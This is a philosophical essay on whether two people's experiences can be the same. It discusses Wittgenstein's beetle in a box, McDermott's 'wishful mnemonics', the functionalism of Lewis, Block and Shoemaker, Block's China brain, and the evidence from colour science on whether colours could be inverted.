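In section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing. He argues that if the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, that use can't be to name the thing in the box.

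Wittgenstein's conclusion is about language. If we treat "pain" as the name of an object that each of us finds inside ourselves, the object "drops out of consideration as irrelevant". People could use the word in exactly the same way whatever the object was like, so the object contributes nothing to the word's meaning.

A sceptic concludes from the same story that every box has definite contents, which may or may not match those of other boxes. For the sceptic, "Is your beetle like mine?" is a meaningful question whose answer nobody can ever know. Wittgenstein's conclusion makes it doubtful that the question means what the sceptic wants it to mean, since "beetle" never stood for the contents of a box.

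*Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum* argues that the usual hypothesis of exchanged colours is more like a fantasy than a false theory, and that we only think we understand the words that state it. Wittgenstein allowed that a single person's colours could be inverted, but denied that this could always be the case. Someone who woke up to find that grass looked red would say so and keep making mistakes, which gives the supposition a use in ordinary life, but a difference that had always been there would have no such effects.

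Commentators disagree about how much Wittgenstein meant to deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, some thought his private language argument committed him to behaviourism, while others assumed that sensations are private and read the argument as showing that nobody can talk about them. The paper *Philosophical Investigations 293* argues against Merrill and Jaakko Hintikka, who thought he accepted private sensations.

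Whatever Wittgenstein intended, we need a further premise to get from "the contents of the box don't affect the meaning of the word" to "there is no fact about whether the contents match". Two neighbours can each call a key "the house key". The cut of each key doesn't affect what the phrase means, but there is still a fact about whether the cuts match.

A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that we know what it is for two keys to match because we can lay one on top of the other, but we have no such standard for sensations. Suppose you feel an itch and call it S, and tomorrow you have a fainter feeling that tingles more. Naming the first itch does not settle whether the new feeling is also S, because the itch came with no rule for what else counts as the same. On the encyclopedia's reading, even itching gets its identity from a practice of expression, reaction and speech that other people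 could share.

This is a good argument against the idea that naming a sensation once is enough to give the name a meaning. It is less effective against a realist who says that today's itch and tomorrow's tingle resemble each other to some degree, whether or not anyone has a word for the resemblance. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, Block draws almost the opposite lesson from exchanged colours. He concludes that natural language can't fully capture some contents of experience, and so he treats the absence of character from public meaning as a limitation of words.

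Neither Block nor Wittgenstein can use a shared word alone as the criterion for whether two experiences are alike. Block thinks the word leaves out phenomenal character, and for Wittgenstein a word like "pain" has its meaning only as part of a practice that also includes wincing, rubbing the sore place and asking for help.

### Learning from examples

That practice depends on some agreement among people before they share any words. Most children can be trained to look where an adult points, while cats react to pointing in many different ways. A pointing finger could in theory indicate a place two kilometres to the north, or the finger itself, as Ismael observes, but in practice people look at the object in front of it.

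Pointing out a property such as redness takes more than this. The teacher shows the learner some things that are red and some that aren't, then leaves the learner to sort new cases. A tomato and a strawberry have many features in common besides their colour, and no finite set of examples determines how to sort the next object. Ismael argues that the lesson succeeds only because teacher and learner share a sense of which group a new object is closer to. They can't state this standard while they are building their first common language, because they don't yet have the words. Later they can define a word by some other relation, such as using "water" to mean whatever is physically similar to a given sample. She takes the standard behind the earliest lessons to be similarity in experience.

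If she is right, shared words are evidence of more than a shared list of objects. But they require only that the learner find a new object closer to the examples than to the foils whenever the teacher does. The numbers below are invented positions for four objects on a scale of how they look to three people.

| Object | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brick | 2 | 8 | 4 |
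| Carrot | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Lemon | 9 | 1 | 81 |

Ann points to the tomato as red and to the carrot as not red. For her the brick is 2 units from the tomato and 3 from the carrot, so she calls it red. The distances are the same for Ben, whose scale is reversed. For Cara they are 4 and 21. All three call the brick red and the lemon not red, although Ben's experiences are in different places from Ann's and Cara's are spaced differently. Sorting objects the same way therefore guarantees only that certain comparisons have the same result.

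Agreement in the use of colour words doesn't even guarantee that two people are using the same sense. A woman blind from birth could carry a sensor that plays a higher note the more long-wave light an object reflects compared with medium-wave light. Her parents could hold tomatoes and lettuces up to the sensor until she learned to sort new objects as they do. She would then agree with them about which things are red, although she would be going by how the notes sound and they by how the colours look. Nobody would conclude that her experience of a tomato is like theirs.

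Ismael is discussing people, and she assumes that they have experiences to compare. A simple program can also store examples and foils, measure the light from a new object and give it the name of the nearest example. Learning from examples therefore requires some measure of likeness, but we need other reasons to think the likeness is experienced.

### A token named RED

Someone might hope to learn more by looking inside people for the state that stands for red than by relying on what they say. Computer programs provide a simple example, because programmers name their states and data structures. If two programs both enter a state called RED when a camera faces a tomato, one might conclude that both represent the tomato in the same way, and perhaps that it would look the same to both if they were conscious.

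In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues against a similar temptation and admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed. He called names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics". According to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, programmers choose these names for what they would like a program to do, not for what it does. Even "is a", the name for a link through which one entry inherits properties from another, can suggest more than the program achieves.

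*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Drew McDermott's advice on naming parts of a program. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question". He should call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. The paper argues that names like UNDERSTAND, even when experts use them as shorthand, mislead the public and can also affect how experts think about their own systems.

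McDermott was writing about understanding, but his advice applies at least as well to experience. We can at least test a program whose main loop is called UNDERSTAND by giving it a text and asking questions about it. We have no comparable test of whether a state called RED is like your experience of a tomato, so that name is even more likely to go unchallenged.

Adding a definition to the program doesn't determine what its labels stand for. If the programmer stores the entry "RED: the colour of ripe tomatoes", TOMATO is just another token inside the program. Ismael discusses a similar problem with maps. An atlas key may link blue areas to the word "lake", but this helps only readers who already know what "lake" means, and nothing in a map or a description determines what its symbols stand for.

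### Exchanging the names

We can make McDermott's test precise by renaming every state of a system at once. If s(t) now stands for the state of the whole system, the earlier rules for functional organisation become

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t)) and y(t+1) = g(s(t)).

Let ρ be any one-to-one exchange of names, for example one that turns RED into GREEN and GREEN into RED. Rewrite the rules to match:

f′(ρ(s), x) = ρ(f(s, x)) and g′(ρ(s)) = g(s).

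If the renamed system starts in the state ρ(s(0)) and receives the same inputs, its next state is f′(ρ(s(0)), x(0)) = ρ(f(s(0), x(0))) = ρ(s(1)). The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the system is in state ρ(s(t)) at every step t. Its outputs are g′(ρ(s(t))) = g(s(t)), the same as before. The tomato now puts the system into a state called GREEN, and that state makes it say "red".

A believer in inverted qualia might object that this proves nothing about character, because two systems with the same causal relations could still have different experiences. The objection has some force if swapping the names also swaps two physical states. For example, if a computer stores the letters R-E-D as a pattern of voltages, swapping the letters also swaps the voltages, as in the step from machine A to machine D. That may matter to experience, but if it does, it matters because of the voltages,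 and the criterion has become physical make-up.

Many programs involve no such exchange. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, usually replaces the names of states with numbers. Two texts that differ only in these names can therefore produce the same instructions, and two identical computers can run them with no physical difference between them. If the names determined the character of experience, tomatoes would look different to the two computers because of words in files that neither computer reads.

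Some programs use the spelling of their tokens. If a program prints the name of its current state, renaming its RED state GREEN makes it print "GREEN" when it detects a tomato. The spelling is one of the causes of the program's behaviour, so a renaming that preserves all the causal relations must also change the printing rule.

The exchange of names showed that states with different names can be alike in every other respect. States can also share a name and have almost nothing else in common. In one perceiver, RED is the state that ripe tomatoes cause and that leads to the word "red". In another, equally complex perceiver, RED is the state that burns cause, and it makes the perceiver snatch its hand away and cry out. If the shared name gave the two states the same character, a burn would feel to the second perceiver the way a tomato looks to the first.

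A defender of internal labels can fairly reply that a label is meant to be a state with causes and effects, not just a name. In a working visual system, RED would be the state that long-wave light produces, that the system compares with its states for orange and green, and that it uses to find ripe fruit and remember where it was. The patterns that Lindsey injected into language models are a real example of such states. He named each one after the word the model had been preparing to talk about, but his results would have been the same if he had called the pattern for "dust" G0034.

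This defence therefore gives up the label, because removing the name while keeping the causes and effects would take away nothing that matters to the defender. If learning the word "crimson" made someone better at telling crimson from vermilion, that improvement would be an effect of learning the word and would count like any other effect. The defender is now proposing that experiences are alike when they have the same functional role.

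## Functional role as the measure of sameness

Functionalism is the view that a state is pain, or an experience of red, because of its functional role. That role includes the state's links to other mental states, which separates functionalism from behaviourism. According to Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, functionalists add mental states to the behaviourists' sensory inputs and actions, so that pain is a disposition to act in certain ways and enter certain other mental states, given certain inputs and the mental states one is already in. Putnam's X-worlder never winces, but his pain still makes him wish it would stop, so a functionalist can count it as pain. Block's conversation machine gives Aunt Bertha's answers without the inner states that would lead her to them, so a functionalist can deny that it shares her experiences.

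### Defining a state by its role

If pain is defined partly as a cause of worry, and worry partly as an effect of pain, the definitions seem circular. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) avoided this circularity by adapting a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and he illustrated the method with a murder mystery.

A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, and they learn who is meant only from the parts that X, Y and Z play in the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then Plum is X, Peacock is Y and Mustard is Z. This follows from the way the detective introduced the names, so the guests don't need to adopt it as a further hypothesis.

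The same can be done for pain. Block uses a very small theory, which comes to four clauses:

1. Skin damage causes pain.
2. Pain causes the cry "ouch".
3. Pain causes worry.
4. Worry causes a wrinkled brow.

"Pain" and "worry" are the mental words, so we replace them with the variables F₁ and F₂. The theory then becomes the claim that there are two states, F₁ and F₂, such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂, and F₂ causes a wrinkled brow. This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. We can now define pain:

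x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ related in these ways, and x is in F₁.

The definition is no longer circular, because it mentions skin, a sound and a brow but names no mental state. It also allows F₁ to be made of anything.

"Whatever fills the place" is ambiguous, however. Lewis meant the state that fills it. He argued that pain is by definition the occupant of a certain causal role, that physiologists may discover that some neural state occupies it, and that pain would then be that state. For Block's functionalists, pain is the more abstract property of having some state or other in that role. The two readings therefore differ on what two creatures in pain have in common. If their bodies differ, they share the abstract property, but different states occupy the role in each.

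Lewis's own theory of pain would have far more than four clauses. He proposed to collect all the platitudes about how mental states relate to stimuli, to behaviour and to each other, including only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A few of them could be false, since he required a state to fit only most of them. But if nothing in us came close to fitting them, there would be no such thing as pain.

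Block points out that the four-clause version is easy to satisfy. Someone could build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two suitably connected inner states, and it would feel nothing. Functionalists agree. They claim only that being in pain is the same thing as fitting some much better theory.

### Common sense, psychology and machine tables

Functionalists disagree about where the theory that specifies functional roles should come from. Lewis took it from common sense, because he thought its platitudes about the mind give mental words their meanings. Others expect scientific psychology to supply it, a view Block calls psychofunctionalism.

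Suppose psychologists find that people judge a past pain mostly by its worst moment and its end, while Martians add up every minute of it. If Martians otherwise avoid injury and complain of it as we do, a common-sense functionalist will say they share our pain, because everyday platitudes about pain don't cover this difference. A psychofunctionalist whose theory includes the finding will not. The two may also describe inputs and outputs differently. A common-sense functionalist can refer only to what anyone can observe, such as a nearby flame or a moving hand, while a psychofunctionalist can refer to signals in sensory and motor neurons, which a creature without neurons doesn't have.

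A third version draws on computation and identifies mental states with the states of an abstract machine. Block's example is a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents.

| Input | In state S₁ | In state S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Give nothing, go to S₂ | Give a Coke, go to S₁ |
| Dime (10 cents) | Give a Coke, stay in S₁ | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to S₁ |

The table describes S₁ and S₂ only by their relations to coins, drinks and each other, so any mechanism that follows the table has both states. We might call S₂ "waiting for five more cents", but nobody thinks that the machine wants the money. The proposal is that a person realises a vastly larger table, and that each of the person's mental states is one of the states in it.

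Taken strictly, this version makes it very hard for two systems to share a state. A second vending machine might differ from the first only in keeping the extra nickel when it receives a dime while in S₂. Three of the four squares in its table match the first machine's, but the whole table defines each state, so the machines have no state exactly in common. By the same standard, two people who differed only in whether they would say "damn" or "darn" on stubbing a toe could never have the same experience of a tomato.

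### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) describes two beings that he wanted any theory of pain to allow for. The madman is a human whose pain has unusual effects. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to prevent it. The Martian reacts to injury as we do, but his mind is hydraulic, and the inflation of cavities in his feet plays the role of pain.

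A theory that identifies pain with whatever state plays the pain role in the individual leaves out the madman, while a theory that identifies it with a human brain state leaves out the Martian. *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) describes Lewis's two-step solution. A state is pain for a population if it has the typical causes and effects of pain in nearly all members who are in that state. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the pain role in most people.

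Lewis offered four considerations for choosing the population: (1) it should be the human population, (2) the individual should belong to it, (3) he should not be exceptional in it, and (4) it should be a natural kind, such as a species. The table shows which of these each population meets, as Alward counts them.

| Individual | Humans | Martians | Those mad in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mad human | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 2, 3 |
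| Ordinary Martian | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | – |
| Mad Martian | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |

If the considerations have equal weight, the first two cases come out as Lewis wanted, but the mad Martian's three populations tie. Giving (1) and (3) less weight breaks the tie. Alward then finds that (1) must outweigh (3) for the mad human, who might otherwise belong with some wider genus of animals in which his state plays the role it plays in him. For an intelligent robot, (3) must outweigh (1), so that it belongs with robots of the same design and not with humans.

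A better rule might avoid these difficulties, but the madman's feelings would still depend on what goes on in other people. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide, and a Materialistic Trilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) describes a man in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. On Lewis's theory, the man is in pain. If he killed everyone except those few, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would become hunger although nothing inside him had changed.

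A commenter on Schwitzgebel's article replied that a population can include its dead. A prototype car without seatbelts is still an unusual example of its model, even if the firm goes bankrupt before making another. Lewis could give a similar reply. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), which is mainly about beliefs and desires, he counts both the actual members of a kind and some of the ways they might have been. Killing people would not remove those possibilities. This deals with the massacre, but the man's pain still depends on other people, whether living, dead or merely possible.

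Lewis admitted that making a person's pain depend partly on other people was a drawback of his view. He compared the madman, whose pain lacks its usual role, with a defective pocket calculator. In every other calculator of that model, a certain hardware state plays the role of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. In the defective one the state has different effects, but Lewis thought we would still rightly say that the number was in the register. This works well for calculators, because what their states stand for depends on a shared design. It is less convincing for pain, because whether someone has a toothache doesn't seem to depend on anyone else. Lewis called his view a compromise between the idea that pain could occasionally lack its usual role and the idea that a person's pain is a fact about that person alone. He saw no acceptable way to respect both fully.

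Schwitzgebel thinks materialists are left with three strange options. They can deny that the madman is in pain, deny that the Martian is, or accept that pain depends partly on things outside the sufferer. The last option is especially awkward for anyone looking for a criterion of sameness, because two people's identical brain states could feel different if the people belonged to different kinds.

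Lewis rejected the distinction between explaining when a state counts as pain and explaining how it feels. In the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he considered a person who has never eaten Vegemite and can't learn what it tastes like from any scientific description. He argued that the first taste gives this person no new information, only the abilities to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether to ask for a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. If the taste did supply information missing from every functional and physical account, there would be possibilities alike in every functional and physical respect that still differed in experience, and Lewis conceded that this "would be defeat".

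Even if Lewis was right that for a state to be pain is for it to feel painful, two pains can feel different, as a burn and a cramp do. To say when two experiences match exactly, a functionalist therefore needs a role for each exact quality, not just for painfulness.

### Defining similarity instead of qualities

Sydney Shoemaker doubted that each quality of experience has a functional role of its own. *Functionalism and Qualia* (Shoemaker 1975) allows that colours might look systematically different to two people with the same functional organisation. If so, the way tomatoes look to you could be the way lettuces look to me. Either quality could then play the role of the other, so no description of a role would pick out one quality rather than the other.

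He thought functionalists could accept this. They can define what it is for a person to see something as blue by requiring that some quality regularly goes with blue things in that person, without specifying which. They can also define the relation of similarity between experiences, even if they can't define what it relates.

Suppose you see a brick next to a tomato. Your two experiences resemble each other, and the resemblance tends to make you believe that the brick and the tomato are alike in colour. Shoemaker proposes that qualitative similarity is whatever relation between experiences tends to make a person believe that the objects of those experiences are alike, when the person has both experiences together or remembers one while having the other. Qualitative difference is the relation that tends to produce the belief that the objects differ. These are only tendencies, so if you know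 that a red lamp is shining on a white wall, the wall's resemblance to the tomato won't convince you that the wall is red.

Shoemaker's definition of similar experiences mentions only beliefs about things like bricks and tomatoes, and he assumes that functionalists can already explain such beliefs. It would be simpler to define similar experiences as those that people believe to be similar, but that would be circular.

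Two experiences have the same quality if they are exactly similar, so a functional definition of exact similarity would still tell us what it is for your experience of the tomato today to match yesterday's. The quality itself would have no definition, and we could only point to it, as we do when we speak of the way ripe tomatoes look to us.

But Shoemaker acknowledges that he designed the definition for the experiences of a single person. Nobody has both your experience of the tomato and mine, so no relation between the two tends to make anyone believe anything. He suggests that the comparison might make sense if two people could fuse into one who remembered how things had looked to each of them, but he leaves open whether this is possible. Without such a fusion, his account can establish that crimson looks more like vermilion than like turquoise to both Ann and Ben, but not whether crimson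 looks the same to both of them. He therefore keeps functional role as the criterion of sameness within one person's experience, but no longer claims that it settles whether two people's experiences are the same.

### The nation of China

If a state's functional role doesn't determine which quality it has, perhaps it doesn't guarantee that the state has any. Supposed cases of a system with our functional organisation but no experience are called cases of absent qualia, and Block produced the most famous one.

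He begins with a body that is like yours on the outside but has a crowd of little men in its head. Sense organs switch on lights in the head, and buttons work the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state of a machine table that describes you. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. Every other square of the table has its own man. None of the men needs to be clever, but together they make the body behave just as you would.

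Block then gives the work to the population of China, who communicate by radio with one another and with an artificial body, and who keep this up for perhaps an hour. As an argument about experience, the case has these steps:

1. If functional organisation is enough for experience, anything organised as you are has experiences like yours.
2. The people of China and their radios could be organised as you are.
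3. The whole system would not have experiences like yours. (The citizens would have their own, but nothing would feel the pain when the body burnt its hand.)
4. Functional organisation is therefore not enough for experience.

The second step is wildly unrealistic. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* grants that there are too few people in China, that they would be far too slow, and that they would get bored and make mistakes, but maintains that we can still understand the case and ask whether the system has a mind. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports a more specific objection from Paul and Patricia Churchland, that a table that adequately described the mind would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ little men. A single eye with 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, each either on or off, can be in 2 to the power 10⁸ conditions, or about 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and the table needs a row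 for each. If we can't imagine so many people, we have little reason to trust our sense of what they would jointly feel.

This is a good objection to the version with one person per square, but it doesn't affect a version in which the citizens copy neurons. With 10¹¹ neurons and 10⁹ people, each person would have to stand in for about a hundred neurons, which is impossible in practice, but we can imagine it quite well. *Materialism and Qualia* adds that the argument needs only the possibility of a nation organised like a person and not in pain. That possibility is enough to refute the claim that pain just is a functional state, but not the weaker claim about laws of nature.

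The third step rests on intuition, and Chalmers pointed out that brains seem just as unlikely as nations to have experiences. Block answers that each of us knows first-hand that a creature with a brain can have experiences, which gives us a reason to set aside our doubts about brains but not about nations.

That answer justifies doubting that the nation has experiences, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that it has none. Our first-hand knowledge is also less specific than Block requires. I know that something with both a brain and a certain functional organisation has experiences, but I can't tell by introspection which of the two is responsible.

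### Shoemaker's argument against absent qualia

Shoemaker argued, without relying on intuitions about nations, that absent qualia are impossible. Besides groans and worry, pain causes the belief that one is in pain, and his argument uses this easily overlooked effect.

1. Pain typically makes a person believe that they feel a certain way.
2. Any state with the same functional role as pain would produce the same belief, as well as the same behaviour.
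3. If such a state could lack character, then neither behaviour nor introspection could show that any state has character, including one's own.
4. But people do know by introspection that they have feelings.
5. So a state with the full functional role of pain can't lack character.

A brain scan wouldn't help the sceptic at the third step. It might show that the nation of China lacks a neural state we are in whenever we say we are in pain. But we would first need a reason to think that our own state has phenomenal character, and if our reports and introspection don't provide one, nothing else will.

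Shoemaker assumes that we can know about a feature only if it has effects, and that when people talk about how they feel, they are talking about something they can know. He denies assuming that a claim is meaningless unless someone can check it. His admission that individual qualities have no functional definition complicates the argument, because beliefs about them would then have none either and could not be part of the role of pain. He replies that the argument requires only the belief that one is in a state with some quality or other, which doesn't refer to any particular quality.

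In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block calls this an ingenious defence of functionalism but doesn't accept it. He mainly objects to the third step. An ingredient can help produce a belief in one system even if another system could produce the same belief without it. In the earlier example, water moves the valves in colour-naming machine B, even though its electrical counterpart A names colours just as well without water. Similarly, the character of your pain might cause your belief that you are in pain, even if something with no character could cause the same belief in the nation of China. You could then know about your pain through its effects, as Shoemaker requires.

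This answers the charge that character would have no effects, but it has an awkward consequence. The nation would be as confident of being in pain as you are, and its reasons would seem just as good to it. If Block is right, you know that you are in pain, while the nation only mistakenly believes that it is. The difference lies in what causes the two beliefs, and neither of you can detect it from within. Philosophers who accept that knowledge can depend on such causes will find this tolerable, since most people distinguish seeing a tomato from perfectly hallucinating one in the same way. Shoemaker's supporters will say that a hallucination can at least be about tomatoes, whereas the doubt about the nation is whether anything seems any way to it at all.

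### The problem of grain

A functionalist has to specify how detailed a functional role must be. Block calls a theory "liberal" if it credits too many systems with mental states and "chauvinist" if it credits too few. The four-clause theory of pain is liberal because it applies to a tape recorder with artificial skin. A theory that requires signals in neurons is chauvinist because it rules out pain in the Martian by definition. Block argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

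Functionalists had called it chauvinistic to identify pain with a brain state. Block stresses that to support this charge they must show more than that brains and Martians consist of different materials. Wood, metal and glass differ in their fine structure but can have the same temperature, because their molecules can have the same average energy of motion. Functionalists must also claim that the possible systems with a given role share no interesting physical property, which Block thinks is plausible.

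*Materialism and Qualia* reports that examples like Block's moved some functionalists back towards physical accounts of qualities, because functional descriptions seemed too abstract to capture them. *Functionalism's response to the problem of absent qualia* objects that believers in absent qualia consider only one level of functional analysis, the level of thought. The parts of a neuron have functions too, so a functionalist can make the description more detailed by including them and still be a functionalist.

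Specifying functional organisation in more detail helps exclude the tape recorder, but it also makes it harder to count two people's experiences as the same. No two people have the same number of neurons with the same connections, so they are never functional isomorphs at the neural level. A criterion that required an exact match at that level would imply that nothing has ever looked, smelt or hurt the same to any two people. Some of your own connections changed overnight, so it would also imply that your coffee can't taste as it did yesterday, although it may well do so.

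A functionalist can treat a match at the neural grain as sufficient for sameness but not necessary, as Chalmers does in his principle of organisational invariance. Nothing in the previous paragraph counts against this view. But it leaves nearly every question about real people unanswered, because they don't match at that grain. To say when the tomato looks the same to two people, we need to know which differences between their brains affect how it looks, and we can't learn that from the definition of a state by its role.

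### What a current theory has to explain

Recent functionalists tend to treat this as an experimental question. Thorat and Chopra take functionalism as a working hypothesis and ask what a complete, or "full-stack", theory would have to contain. It would specify the functional organisation that constitutes consciousness, the processes that implement it, and why a creature would have it. It would also account for what they call the explanatory profile, a list of things that need explaining. These include the similarities among colours, the way a pain hurts, how a world appears from a point of view, and the puzzling things people say about experience, such as that it is private and impossible to explain.

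Thorat and Chopra also use a functional profile, which records what people can do with information when they are aware of it and can't do, or do less well, when they aren't. But people are usually unaware of a signal because it is weak, and a weak signal is less useful whether or not they are aware of it. They therefore look for experiments that separate awareness from the amount of information available.

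A patient known as GY has damage to the visual part of his brain and reports seeing almost nothing in half of his visual field. Experimenters adjusted the contrast of striped patterns until he could judge their position about equally well on both sides (76 per cent correct on the normal side and 79 per cent on the blind side). He reported seeing the patterns in 43 per cent of trials on the normal side and 3 per cent on the blind side. When he could bet on his answers, he bet about equally often on each side, but his bets tracked his accuracy better on the normal side (a correlation of 0.52 against 0.30). In this patient, awareness went with a better ability to judge whether his answers were correct.

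In another experiment, people picked out digits from a stream of letters while dots drifted in the background. They did worst when only 5 per cent of the dots moved together, too few for them to detect the direction. At 20 per cent, the motion was easy to see and no longer distracted them. Thorat and Chopra conclude that awareness helps people control what draws their attention. Some processing seems not to require awareness. People briefly linked the tilt of a striped pattern with its location whether or not a second image had hidden the pattern from awareness.

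Thorat and Chopra acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The result about self-assessment comes mainly from one patient, and the result about linking features comes mainly from a single type of experiment. They also say that the profile doesn't determine a theory, and they use Michael Graziano's attention schema theory to illustrate the further step needed to reach one. Graziano starts from the connection between awareness and control of attention, proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, and argues that this model is also why people believe that they have an inner awareness.

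The method is attractive to a functionalist troubled by grain because it replaces a choice between levels of description with a search for the differences that matter. Thorat and Chopra add that a theory has to predict results in humans before anyone extends it to other systems, and has to justify its claim about which features of the organisation must stay the same when the material changes. But so far the experiments compare being aware of something with not being aware of it. The two sides of GY's visual field differ in whether he sees the stripes, not in how the stripes look. To learn which parts of a functional role go with the look of red, an experimenter would have to change how a colour looks to someone while holding fixed what the person can learn from seeing it, and then find out what else had changed.

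## Whether colours could be inverted with nothing else changed

John Locke imagined a man to whom violets look the way marigolds look to everyone else, and marigolds the way violets do. The man has learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so he sorts flowers and talks about them as well as his neighbours do. Locke attributed the difference to the structure of the man's organs. He thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind can't pass into another man's body to see how things appear there.

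Locke suspected that colours look much alike to everyone, though he didn't give his reasons. Nicolas Malebranche had described a similar case some years earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that people see black and white alike, but he doubted that many have exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue.

### From flowers to functional organisation

Locke's man is a problem for behaviourists, but a functionalist can allow that he exists if he is organised differently from his neighbours. In 1972 Block and Jerry Fodor turned the case against functionalism by requiring the two people to have the same functional organisation as well as the same behaviour. Ross's *Spectrum Inversion* specifies that the colour experiences differ even though they have the same causal relations to stimuli, to other mental states and to behaviour.

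1. Two people could have the same functional organisation, look at the same tomato in corresponding states, and have experiences that differ as your experiences of a tomato and a lettuce do.
2. If functional organisation fixed the character of experience, no two people could differ in this way.
3. So functional organisation doesn't fix the character of experience.

"Could" must mean the same thing in both premises. Metaphysical possibility is enough for an argument against the claim that an experience just is a functional state. Block and Fodor supported the first premise by saying that the case is conceptually coherent, so they also need the disputed step from conceivable to possible. The first premise must be stronger in an argument against organisational invariance. It must be that the actual laws permit such a pair, and conceiving of the pair does not show that they do.

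Inverted colours may not be needed to refute functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who accepts the step from conceivable to possible can refute it with a zombie, which is simpler to describe. Shoemaker disagrees, since he thinks inverted colours are coherent and zombies aren't. Inverted colours would add to the case against functionalism if they were a less remote possibility than zombies, especially if human biology allowed them. Much of the debate is therefore about the details of human colour vision.

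### An undetectable exchange needs a symmetry

Ann and Ben, from the earlier discussion of shared words, agree on the names of all colours although Ben's experiences are Ann's after an exchange π. Ben must also agree with her about which colours look alike, since anyone can ask him. Let d(p, q) be the dissimilarity between two experiences p and q. If people's ratings follow how alike their experiences are, Ben's ratings match Ann's only when

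d(π(p), π(q)) = d(p, q)

for every pair. An exchange that meets this condition is a symmetry of the arrangement.

Suppose that there are only four hues, evenly spaced round a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Neighbours are 1 unit apart and opposites 2. Reflecting the circle can swap red and green while leaving yellow and blue in place. Every distance stays the same, because red and green are each 1 unit from both yellow and blue. Now suppose that the gap between red and blue is 1.5 units and the same swap is made. The table gives the distances that Ann and Ben would report between four objects.

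| Pair of objects | Ann, even spacing | Ben, even spacing | Ann, wider gap | Ben, wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and lemon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lemon and lettuce | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lettuce and sky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sky and tomato | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tomato and lettuce | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lemon and sky | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the colours are evenly spaced, Ann and Ben answer every question about similarity the same way. If one gap is wider, Ann finds the tomato less like the sky than the lettuce is, and Ben finds the opposite.

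One irregularity doesn't rule out every exchange. Seven rearrangements of the even circle preserve all distances, not counting the one that leaves every hue in place. After the change, only the one that exchanges red with blue and yellow with green still does. That exchange would also be detectable if the most vivid yellow looked lighter than the most vivid sample of any other hue, because someone with the exchange would say that green looked lightest. To rule out exchanges in human beings, we therefore need to know about all the irregularities of human colour experience.

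### The irregularities of human colour

The colours people see vary in hue, lightness and saturation (vividness). If Locke's exchange were a half-turn of the circle of hues that left lightness and saturation unchanged, tests of his man's colour judgements could reveal it in at least two ways. Yellows are most vivid when light, and blues when darker, so the man would judge the most vivid things he calls blue to be lighter than the most vivid things he calls yellow. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The half-turn would replace the larger set with the smaller one, so the man couldn't tell apart some purples that his neighbours can.

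Palmer found three exchanges that avoid the problem with light yellows. The first swaps red with green. The second swaps blue with yellow and black with white, so that the light, vivid yellows change places with the dark, vivid blues. The third combines the first two.

The philosopher C. L. Hardin and others have cited further irregularities as evidence against such proposals. The larger number of hues between red and blue already counts against exchanging red and green. Darkened yellow turns brown, which people see as a different colour, while darkened blue still looks blue. Under Palmer's second exchange, a person would see brown where most people see pale blue. Pale bluish red is pink, which also seems to be a distinct colour, but pale greenish yellow looks much like vivid greenish yellow. Red also seems warm and blue cool, and Hardin suggests this may not come entirely from learning about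 fire and ice.

These facts vary in strength. An experimenter can measure the number of distinguishable hues. Brown's status as a separate colour might partly reflect how people happen to group shades, and people can learn a new grouping more easily than a new ability to tell shades apart. Even a real difference might be hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* points out that an exchange counts as detectable if it makes any difference to how people are disposed to name or sort colours, and that this difference could be extremely subtle.

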